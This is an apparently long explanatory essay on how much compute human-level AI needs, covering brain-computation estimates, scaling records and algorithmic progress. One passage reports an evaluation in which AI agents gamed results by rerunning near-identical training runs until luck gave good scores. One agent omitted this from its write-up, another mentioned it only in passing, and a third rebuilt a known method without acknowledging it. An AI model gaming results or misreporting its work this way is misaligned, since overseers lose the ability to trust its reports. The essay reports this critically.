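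In July 2026 Sutton left John Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, and started Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas." He said on Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. A high-end gaming GPU can draw 450 watts, so Sutton, who made the most famous argument for compute, is aiming for less power than Byrnes is.

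Today's chips couldn't do this. Moving one bit from a data-center GPU's memory to its arithmetic circuits takes around 4 picojoules. At one byte per parameter, reading a trillion parameters once would therefore take about 32 joules before any arithmetic, or 1.6 seconds of a 20-watt budget. Sutton suggests a more brain-like and parallel machine that leaves data where it is, as Jin (2026) reports in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*. He also has an outline of the algorithm, but he admits that nobody can build it yet and that AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years, as Hu (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*.

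### The record by 2026

Supporters of scale can point to what bigger systems have actually done. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can get, in terms of the time a skilled person needs for it, before an AI fails half the time. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, lists these results:

| Year | Model | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
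| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

That is a factor of 1,440, or more than ten doublings, in about four years. Later models have gone further. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving quickly, and that METR was finding them harder to measure.

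Several forecasts about what scaling couldn't do, or couldn't do soon, have been wrong. In 2022 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves along when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models could answer questions like that. A 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers put even odds on AI being able to download and fine-tune a language model by itself by 2028, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done something similar, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Given a brief prompt, Sol found suitable settings, chose the GPUs and ran the script for Luna's post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. An OpenAI employee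 later qualified this account, and running a script is easier than inventing a method. But the researchers were forecasting when AI could carry out the training, and their estimate was too late.

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of competition problems on which the language models of the time scored below 10%. Extrapolating from how scores rose with model size, they calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, so they expected progress to require new algorithms. About a year later Google's Minerva reached 50% with 540 billion parameters.

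Besides making Minerva bigger, Google gave it extra training on mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that adding parameters alone was hopeless, but they didn't foresee that the missing ideas would be so simple, or that some of them would need a large model to work at all. When other Google researchers asked small models to write out their reasoning, the models did no better and sometimes worse. The benefit appeared at around 100 billion parameters.

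METR's results have the same complication. Between 2022 and 2026 developers increased compute, improved their data and changed their training methods, so the table can't show how much progress compute alone would have produced. Despite this progress, when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

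### Ideas that make more compute usable

Minerva fits a third position, that insight and scale mostly work together. On this view, many algorithmic ideas are valuable mainly because they let developers use more compute without the training run failing, and less because they save compute at a given size.

Training stability is a good example. The error signal used to adjust each parameter travels back through the network one layer at a time. Suppose each layer makes the signal 10% larger. Ten layers multiply it by 2.6, which does little harm, but a hundred layers multiply it by almost 14,000, and the parameters jump to useless values. If each layer instead makes the signal 10% smaller, less than 0.003% of it remains after a hundred layers, and the early layers learn almost nothing. Researchers fixed this by choosing the random starting values more carefully, rescaling the numbers that pass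 between layers, and giving the signal a path around each layer. Someone who trained only ten-layer networks might not have seen much need for these fixes.

Memory limits work in a similar way. Training takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so if every chip holds a full copy of everything, GPUs with 80 GB each can't train a model of more than 5 billion parameters, no matter how many the developer owns. Llama 3.1 405B would need about 6.5 TB. A 2019 technique called ZeRO splits this data among the chips and fetches it as needed, so that with 1,000 GPUs each one stores 6.5 GB. ZeRO doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, and it only makes bigger models possible for developers who have multiple GPUs to split the data among.

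The simplest way to compute attention uses a lot of memory because it stores a table with a score for every pair of tokens. For a text of 2,000 tokens, that is 4 million scores, or 8 MB at two bytes each. For 128,000 tokens it is 33 GB, and a model needs many such tables. FlashAttention, from 2022, works through the table in small blocks without storing all of it, and gives the same result apart from rounding. It saves time on short texts and makes it possible to process long ones.

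If most insights are like these, better ideas will lead companies to build more data centers, since each idea gives them a use for more chips. That would explain why years of algorithmic progress have coincided with record spending. But the pattern comes only from ideas that researchers have found and adopted so far. Companies with large clusters naturally look for ideas that help large clusters, so the pattern is weak evidence about whether Byrnes's kind of idea exists.

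### How much compute it takes to find an idea

Supporters of scale also argue that developing algorithmic insights takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, say that more compute lets researchers run more experiments to check whether an algorithmic idea works. Inverted Passion's *Why frontier labs are scaling-pilled* argues that a company can order a million GPUs and predict roughly what it will get, but nobody can order a scientist like Einstein. The company can then use the GPUs to search for better algorithms, which make the GPUs more productive. The essay accepts that using knowledge takes far fewer resources than finding it, so people with less hardware could follow after a delay.

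How much compute have good ideas needed in the past? Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, took 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the calculation in the experiments that each original paper describes. The range is enormous. The table gives some of his estimates, along with the time a gaming GPU would need for the same work at full speed:

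| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the paper's experiments | Time on one gaming GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 6 days |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 3 months |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 9 months |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 45 years |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 147 years |

The transformer was developed on one machine with eight GPUs that together were about as fast as a single gaming card is now. Half of the innovations would still have been possible if a government had limited each project to the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

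His other results favor the supporters of scale. Excluding the nine innovations that used almost no calculation, the compute used to develop a new idea grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware by a factor of 2.1. The training compute a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Ideas that use almost no calculation can still need a lot of hardware. Seven of the nine excluded innovations needed the equivalent of roughly 5 to 480 H100s, mostly because they are ways of spreading a training run over many chips.

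The same figures complicate *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton expected compute to become abundant because it would keep getting cheaper. The amount of compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, which means it doubles about every two and a half years, but the record for computing capacity at one site has been doubling every seven months. Most of that growth comes from companies spending more money, and it could stop if investors lost patience.

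Barnett counts only published experiments. He leaves out failed attempts, earlier work that an idea built on, and later tests that showed it still worked in bigger models, so the innovations took more compute than his totals show. Researchers could also have managed with less compute, and might have if they'd had less hardware, so his totals don't show the minimum needed either. He also chose innovations that went into two large models, which would leave out any idea that helps only small ones.

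### Gains that small experiments miss

Later tests matter because the method that does better in a small experiment can do worse at larger scale. Suppose the two methods from the earlier example, the old one with an exponent of 0.15 and the new one with 0.2, perform equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10¹⁷, the old method gets the same result as the new one with less than half the compute. At 10¹⁹, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of about 2, and at 10²⁴ the gain is 100. A researcher who could run only the smallest test would probably drop the new method.

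The researcher could do better by training several small models of different sizes and comparing how fast the error falls. This works if the error curves stay smooth and the measurements are precise. The method doesn't help with problems that only appear in large models, like an error signal that grows out of control after a hundred layers.

Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, took little compute to discover, but making it work at full size took a company with a large cluster. It came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, it cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. A small group can easily run experiments of that size. But when the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried Muon on larger models, it had to change the method to keep training stable. For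 Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, it needed a further fix because some of the attention scores had grown far too large.

### Whether a small group could do it

Byrnes doesn't think this history applies to the algorithm he expects. He subtitled *Foom & Doom 1* "Brain in a box in a basement", and he has in mind a small group that finds a qualitatively different algorithm without a big cluster. His estimates are at least consistent with each other. If training a human-level system takes around 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, the compute used for the multi-token prediction paper would cover about 150 training runs. The group wouldn't need to guess from a small model how a giant one would behave, because it could build the full-size system.

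The transformer gives Byrnes some support, because eight people designed it with a trivial amount of compute by current standards, and it changed the field. But they tested it on translation, where it was a moderate improvement, and it took years of scaling by other people to find out what it could do. Byrnes's reply also relies on training needing little compute, which is the point in dispute. If a brain-like learner needed a thousand times more compute than he thinks, a small group might have the right algorithm and see only a program that didn't learn much.

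*10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 forum post, offers a position between the two. It says that earlier AI systems were too small for many good ideas to work at all, but that the field had now passed that threshold. It predicts that progress would then be limited mainly by researchers' time to think of ideas and test them. One commenter disagreed and said the bottleneck would be hardware, "as it has always been." Barnett's trend seems to support the commenter, though researchers with a lot of compute tend to use it whether or not they need to.

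### Can AI models invent a training method?

If the bottleneck is researchers' time, AI models might relieve it, and companies could then turn compute directly into insight. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 with InnovationEval, which gives an AI agent a research problem that people have recently solved and checks whether the agent can find a comparable solution without having seen theirs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

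The human solution was a post-training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In ordinary reinforcement learning on code or mathematics, the model makes an attempt and gets a single score, which doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, points out that more feedback is often available, such as an error message from the program the model wrote. SDPO shows the model that message, checks how its prediction for each token would change, and trains it to make the improved predictions without the message. The model acts as its own teacher and gets feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole attempt.

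Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

Neither method came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. At similar training times, and without the gains that came from outside the rules of the task, it achieved 15%, and it seems to have reused methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

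Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. The transcripts show that they knew what this would do. Fable 5 wrote that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. This is a problem for the idea that companies can simply use their GPUs to search for efficiency gains because efficiency is easy to measure. When measurements are noisy, a better score can come from luck as well as from a good idea, and a person still has to work out which of the two produced it.

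Newer models did better, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, since both showed signs of remembering it. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but that model didn't match SDPO's score either. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as does having them.

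Lack of compute probably doesn't explain why the agents didn't find anything new. If the GPUs were H100s, 3,000 hours would allow up to 10²² FLOP, more than 200 times what the experiments in the transformer paper took.

This was one task, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. The agents handled the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

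## How much computation the human brain suggests is needed

Byrnes's belief that a gaming GPU could run human-level AI depends on an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. A computer that did the same computation should be able to do the same thinking, so human-level AI should need no more compute than that to run, and might need less with a better design.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares the reasoning to planning a bridge. If the only bridge across a river is steel, an engineer can study it and work out that 100,000 bricks would do the same job. The engineer then knows that a brick bridge needs at most 100,000 bricks, but not how few a clever builder could use.

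The bound gives no reason to think that anyone will find the brain's algorithm. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Existing hardware was fast enough, since a detailed electrical model of 302 neurons would need less than 0.001% of a gaming GPU's processing power. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502, the processor in several early home computers. Although they could observe and change anything inside it, the methods didn't explain how it processes information.

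The bound also doesn't guarantee that a silicon chip suits the algorithm. Some differences favor the chip. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum, which contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, is mostly a workaround for slow nerve signals, and a chip wouldn't need one. But the brain stores information in the same connections that do its calculations, whereas a GPU has to fetch everything from a separate memory. So the same algorithm could need less arithmetic on a GPU and still run badly.

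### Counting synapses and spikes

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike reaches the next neuron through a connection called a synapse, and the strength of the synapse determines how far the spike pushes that neuron towards firing or away from it. Carlsmith's main method multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

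The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Several earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second per neuron. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes take energy. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

The third number is the most speculative. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes 1 FLOP. But a real synapse's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, and one researcher assigns 40 FLOP to that. Carlsmith uses 100 as his upper figure to allow for other complications. The low end is then 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high end is 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

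Neurons also combine their inputs, which determines whether they fire. A simple model of this takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or around 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁷ for the whole brain. Some artificial neural networks that imitate single neurons use 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell. If every neuron needed that much, the total would be 10¹⁸ to 10²¹, but imitating a cell accurately may take far more computation than doing the cell's job.

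Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He isn't a neuroscientist, and the experts he consulted disagreed with each other. Moravec reached his older figure of 10¹⁴ by estimating the computation needed to do the retina's job and scaling it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

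### From Carlsmith's range to one gaming GPU

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's calculation and reduces each number. He thinks there are about 10¹⁴ synapses, and that the higher count comes partly from assuming that all neurons have as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1. He uses 1 FLOP per spike, and cites a theory that cortical neurons partly do simple logic (ANDs and ORs), which would take even less computation.

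These changes leave him with 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If he also applied his factor of 100 for understanding the algorithm instead of simulating neurons, he would get 10¹¹ to 10¹². He instead keeps 10¹⁴ as a "very conservative upper bound", which is close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of an Nvidia RTX 4090, the gaming GPU in the earlier examples. This is the basis of his 75% credence that one such GPU is enough.

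Each of Byrnes's choices is defensible, but they all lower the estimate. The safety margin comes mostly from the unjustified factor of 100. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵, running one human-level AI would take 12 RTX 4090s, and at 10¹⁷ it would take 1,200. In early 2023, the median estimate from 108 forecasters on Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷, though the AI they were asked about didn't have to match von Neumann.

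These differences matter a lot to someone with one gaming PC and much less to the owner of a data center. At its theoretical speed in August, Colossus 2 could do the arithmetic for 22,000 brains at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s each, or 22 million at Byrnes's figure.

Byrnes names several ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers reach human-level AI without discovering one of the brain's important tricks, use scale to make up for its absence, and still haven't found the trick a few years later. In that case, the brain would still show that cheap hardware was enough, but nobody would know how to run human-level AI on it.

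### Storing what a brain knows

Carlsmith's estimates assume that the computer has plenty of memory and can read it fast enough. In 2023 Byrnes tried to work out how much memory it would need, and estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB of learned information.

He reached this estimate by comparing people with GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. He guesses that developers could compress GPT-3 to 100 GB, and that it would still contain 100 times as much knowledge as any person has about things like vocabulary, insects and celebrity gossip. A person's knowledge of this kind would then fit in about 1 GB. He thinks it takes up roughly a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold 10 GB. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB.

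An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and could read 10 GB about 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is probably enough for human-speed thought, especially since people don't seem to search their whole memory each time they think. For example, someone looking at a painting may not notice that it resembles a friend's old drawing until the friend mentions the drawing.

The comparison with GPT-3 is the weak point. One reader objected that it assumes a language model of that period already stored everything human language ability requires, and whether it did is the hardest part of the question.

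Byrnes's figure of 10 GB comes to about 0.001 bits for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Carlsmith cites a 2015 study's estimate of at least 4.7 bits per synapse, which would total at least 59 TB. Byrnes accepts that his figure is surprisingly low, but he points out that synapses do calculations as well as storing information. A fact that the brain uses in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. The visual cortex also has to learn to detect edges separately in hundreds of thousands of places, while a program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere.

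In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes calculates that the text would compress to about 3 GB, and possibly much more. Peek had also memorized phone books, which are harder to compress.

Byrnes says this doesn't change his 75%, since he had already allowed for errors of that size. But if the true amount is near 100 GB, holding it would take five RTX 4090s, unless the software kept most of it in the PC's slower main memory and fetched it when needed. That could work if most memories are inactive, but it would be a problem if the algorithm had to consult all of them several times a second.

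### Cannell's objection

According to Byrnes, Jacob Cannell thinks that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory required, not the arithmetic. Storing every synapse would take a similar number. At one byte each, 100 trillion synapses take up 100 TB, which would fill 1,250 data-center GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. A reader of Byrnes's post made a similar calculation with 68 trillion synapses and found that 17 H100s could do the arithmetic. Storing those synapses at one byte each would take 68 TB, which would fill 850 H100s.

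As Byrnes understands it, Cannell objects that a compressed version of the brain's knowledge would take much more computation to use. Programs often face this trade-off between memory and computation. A program can store a three-dimensional scene as a small neural network, but it must then run the whole network to find the color of a single point. If it stores the points in a tree instead, it needs far more memory but can find one point among a billion in about 30 steps. The brain may store its knowledge more like the tree, in which case no machine could match it with both the small memory and the low FLOP/s that Byrnes estimates.

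Byrnes replies that if the brain's bulky storage saved calculation, the brain should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of the cortex does 3 × 10¹² FLOP in 0.3 seconds, roughly the time he allows for one thought. He puts a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 at about a tenth of that, though the 6 × N rule gives about 10¹² FLOP, or a third. Either way, the brain doesn't appear to save any calculation. But this assumes that processing one token is worth about as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought. If a thought is worth a hundred tokens, the brain needs far less computation than GPT-3 for the same amount of thinking.

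GPUs are also inefficient at running sparse networks, in which most pairs of neurons aren't directly connected. GPUs are fastest when multiplying large, full tables of numbers. One commenter on the post estimates that running the brain's network as full tables, mostly of zeros, would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Skipping the zeros would avoid most of that arithmetic, but the GPU would then have to fetch about one byte per operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which is the memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s.

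Reading the weights once for many users, as in the 80-user example, works only if every copy of the model has the same weights. Byrnes expects real AGI to keep learning by changing its weights while it works, so copies doing different jobs would end up with different weights, and each might need its own memory.

Byrnes has come to accept part of the case for more memory. In his 2024 update, he distinguishes the knowledge a brain ends up with from the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to track an enormous number of tentative ideas, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence for one builds up. After training, developers can discard most of these ideas and compress the rest, so a system might run on one GPU even though training it took hundreds. He still mostly doesn't expect memory to be a bottleneck, because he guesses that tracking these ideas matters for less than 1% of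 the spikes passing through synapses.

### Twenty years of learning

People learn as they go, so the compute needed to train a brain is just its speed multiplied by the time it spends learning. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds. At Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a brain does about 6 × 10²² FLOP by the age of 20. The table gives the time that RTX 4090s would need for the same amount of calculation at full speed, assuming they had enough memory:

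| Brain's speed | FLOP in 20 years | One RTX 4090 | 1,000 RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's low end) | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.4 years | 21 hours |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Byrnes) | 6 × 10²² | 24 years | 9 days |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's central figure) | 6 × 10²³ | 240 years | 3 months |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's high end) | 6 × 10²⁵ | 24,000 years | 24 years |

So even if Byrnes is right about the brain, a developer who wanted results quickly would want many chips. Few researchers would wait 24 years to find out whether an idea worked, and they would probably need many attempts. Byrnes's 2025 guess for training compute, about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, is 25 times lower than his figure for the brain implies. The lower number depends on achieving much of the saving he expects from understanding the algorithm.

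A single learner using many chips to get through 20 years of learning in nine days would have to run at more than 800 times human speed. It could read or practice in a simulator that fast, but it couldn't talk with people or handle real objects. Developers could instead train 1,000 copies on different things and merge the results. Nobody knows how well that would work, because the learning algorithm hasn't been found.

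Very rough estimates put the compute for the largest training runs at 2,400 to 24,000 times Byrnes's figure for a 20-year-old. Companies seldom publish the numbers, but Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts current frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters and their training data at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. With 50 trillion tokens, the 6 × N × D rule gives 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is too high if the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If they use a tenth, the total is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The small 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example also took 11 times as much compute as Byrnes's figure.

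At Carlsmith's high end, the difference nearly disappears, because a 20-year-old brain has done about 40% as much computation as the lower estimate for a frontier model. Uncertainty about the brain therefore matters more for training a model than for running one. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a company would need a million RTX 4090s to match 20 years of brain computation in nine days, and only a few organizations could afford that many.

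People also differ from language models in how much computation training takes relative to use. Raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much brain computation as the engineer then uses in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. One explanation is that a brain has enough capacity to keep learning usefully for millions of years, but people die long before that. Byrnes thinks this is partly right but doubts that it explains most of the difference.

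### Why people need so little data

Patel calculates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. A model trained on 50 trillion tokens uses 250,000 times as much text. Patel also compares a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving cars. The cars have needed at least 1,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's first 16 years count as training.

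This difference in sample efficiency is some of the best evidence that a very different learning algorithm exists, but it isn't direct evidence that the algorithm would need little compute. The model with 8 billion parameters trained on 75,000 times as much text as a person takes in, but used only 11 times as much compute as Byrnes's figure for the brain. By these figures, the brain does thousands of times more calculation per word than the model, though much of it goes into seeing, moving and other functions.

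Developers can make the same trade on a small scale. A model trained four times on the same text uses as much compute as one trained once on four times as much text, and does almost as well with a quarter of the data.

A common objection to comparisons like Patel's is that evolution did much of the training before birth. Patel answers that the genome is far too small to hold a trained model's parameters. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good goals to learn from, and that the rest is learned from experience. If so, the lifetime figure leaves out the computation needed to find those settings. Testing 1,000 possible settings for a full 20-year lifetime each, at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though shorter tests might rule out most of them.

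Adults also draw on what they learned in childhood. In an exchange with Byrnes, Knoche describes learning to drive as fine-tuning after "a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". But current models need a lot of data even for skills they learn after pretraining. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, whereas companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples of a single skill for models that have already read much of the internet.

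Children also see, hear and touch things, and Patel estimates that counting this sensory input would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He doesn't think the extra input explains the gap, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

The brain's size may help explain why people learn from less data than language models do, but the scaling law limits how much it can explain. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of Patel's 5-trillion-parameter model, and larger models need less data to reach a given error. If both of the law's exponents are 0.3 and the developer has divided compute optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term and the data term are equal. Infinitely many parameters would remove the parameter term, so the data term could double without raising the total error.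 The data term doubles when the amount of data falls by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. Patel gets roughly the same answer from the published constants of Chinchilla, a 2022 scaling study, and concludes that people must be on a different curve.

That conclusion applies to models trained in the usual way. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training extremely oversized networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, using unusually large parameter updates. This method might produce a different curve. The essay suggests that brains do something similar, and that the method would need less data and compute. If it worked, memory could become the main expense, much as Cannell expects.

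Poor sample efficiency may not matter much to a company with many customers. Each person has to learn separately, but one training run can serve billions of sessions, so Patel thinks companies can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still make money. A $1 billion training run spread over 10 billion sessions costs 10 cents a session. Somebody with one GPU and no customers can't spread the cost. Sharing a training run also works best for skills that many users need. If a job depends on knowledge that only one office has, the model has to learn it from whatever examples that office has, and a person would usually need fewer.

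## How much compute better algorithms have saved so far

Byrnes guesses that a new kind of algorithm would cut training compute by a factor of about 1,000. Researchers' estimates of how much the algorithms invented since 2012 have already cut it range from a factor of less than 100 to a factor of 22,000. Most of the disagreement is about whether a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a big one.

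### A gain that changes with scale

People usually quote a compute-equivalent gain as a single number, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function of compute, f(C). If a model trained with the old algorithm uses C FLOP, the new algorithm reaches the same performance with C / f(C) FLOP.

Suppose the error above the floor is a × C^(−α) with the old algorithm and b × C^(−β) with the new one. The two runs perform equally well when

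a × C^(−α) = b × (C / f)^(−β)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same for every C. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with C. If β is smaller, the gain shrinks as C grows, and once C is large enough the new algorithm is worse than the old one.

C in this formula is the old algorithm's compute, and measuring the saving from the new algorithm's compute gives a different number. In the earlier example, the exponents are 0.15 and 0.2 and the two methods perform equally at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Matching a new-method run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 100 times as much compute with the old method, while matching an old-method run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 32 times less with the new one. Both numbers are correct, but the larger one often describes a saving that nobody has made, because nobody would have done the old-method run it assumes.

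### An estimate from 231 published models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected data on 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, including each model's size (N), its amount of training data (D), and how well it predicted the text in standard test sets. They then fitted the usual scaling law, but multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. A billion-parameter model from 2020 therefore counts as larger than one from 2015, and the fit determines how much larger.

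Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months in the preprint and a 90% range of 2 to 22 months in the published version.

Extended over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute. (Gundlach and colleagues give the same figure for 2012–2023.) Developers' use of compute grew about a million-fold over those nine years, so even on this estimate, hardware contributed more than algorithms.

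Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation. No later model in their data matches an earlier one while using even 10,000 times less compute. They also write that their work gives no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones by using every modern improvement.

The published results also assume fixed exponents, which is a less obvious problem. Versions in which the exponents changed over time fitted almost as well, so the results don't show whether the savings came from a steady flow of new ideas or from a few ideas that became more valuable as training runs got bigger.

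### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undid one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

| Improvement | What it changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | the function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding | how the model represents word order | 1.44× |
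| Earlier normalization | the point at which each layer rescales its numbers | 1.87× |
| Learning-rate schedule | how the size of parameter updates changes during training | under 1.05× |
| AdamW | the rule for updating parameters | 1.67× |

These gains don't multiply. When the researchers undid four of the improvements together (all except AdamW), the loss was 1.33×, not the 3.55× predicted by multiplying the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T because its other parts were designed for a different engine, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

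They did the same for the whole change from LSTMs, which language models commonly used before Transformers, to a modern Transformer. The separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured gain from the whole change was 7.9×. Adding other people's estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76×. Josephson and his colleagues also found a modest effect in a separate small experiment, where three common improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5× on a model with 165 million parameters.

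So at small scale the experiments account for less than 100 of the 22,000. That leaves a factor of a few hundred to explain.

### Where the large gains come from

To look for it, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. With the fitted constants (39.7 and 86.2), the formula becomes roughly

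f(C) = 0.00024 × C^0.28

That is about 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 14 at 10¹⁷, and it would be about 340 at 10²² if the curves continue that far. A Transformer without the modern improvements had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's. The improvements in the table therefore seem to help about equally at every scale, and the large, growing gain comes from the switch to Transformers.

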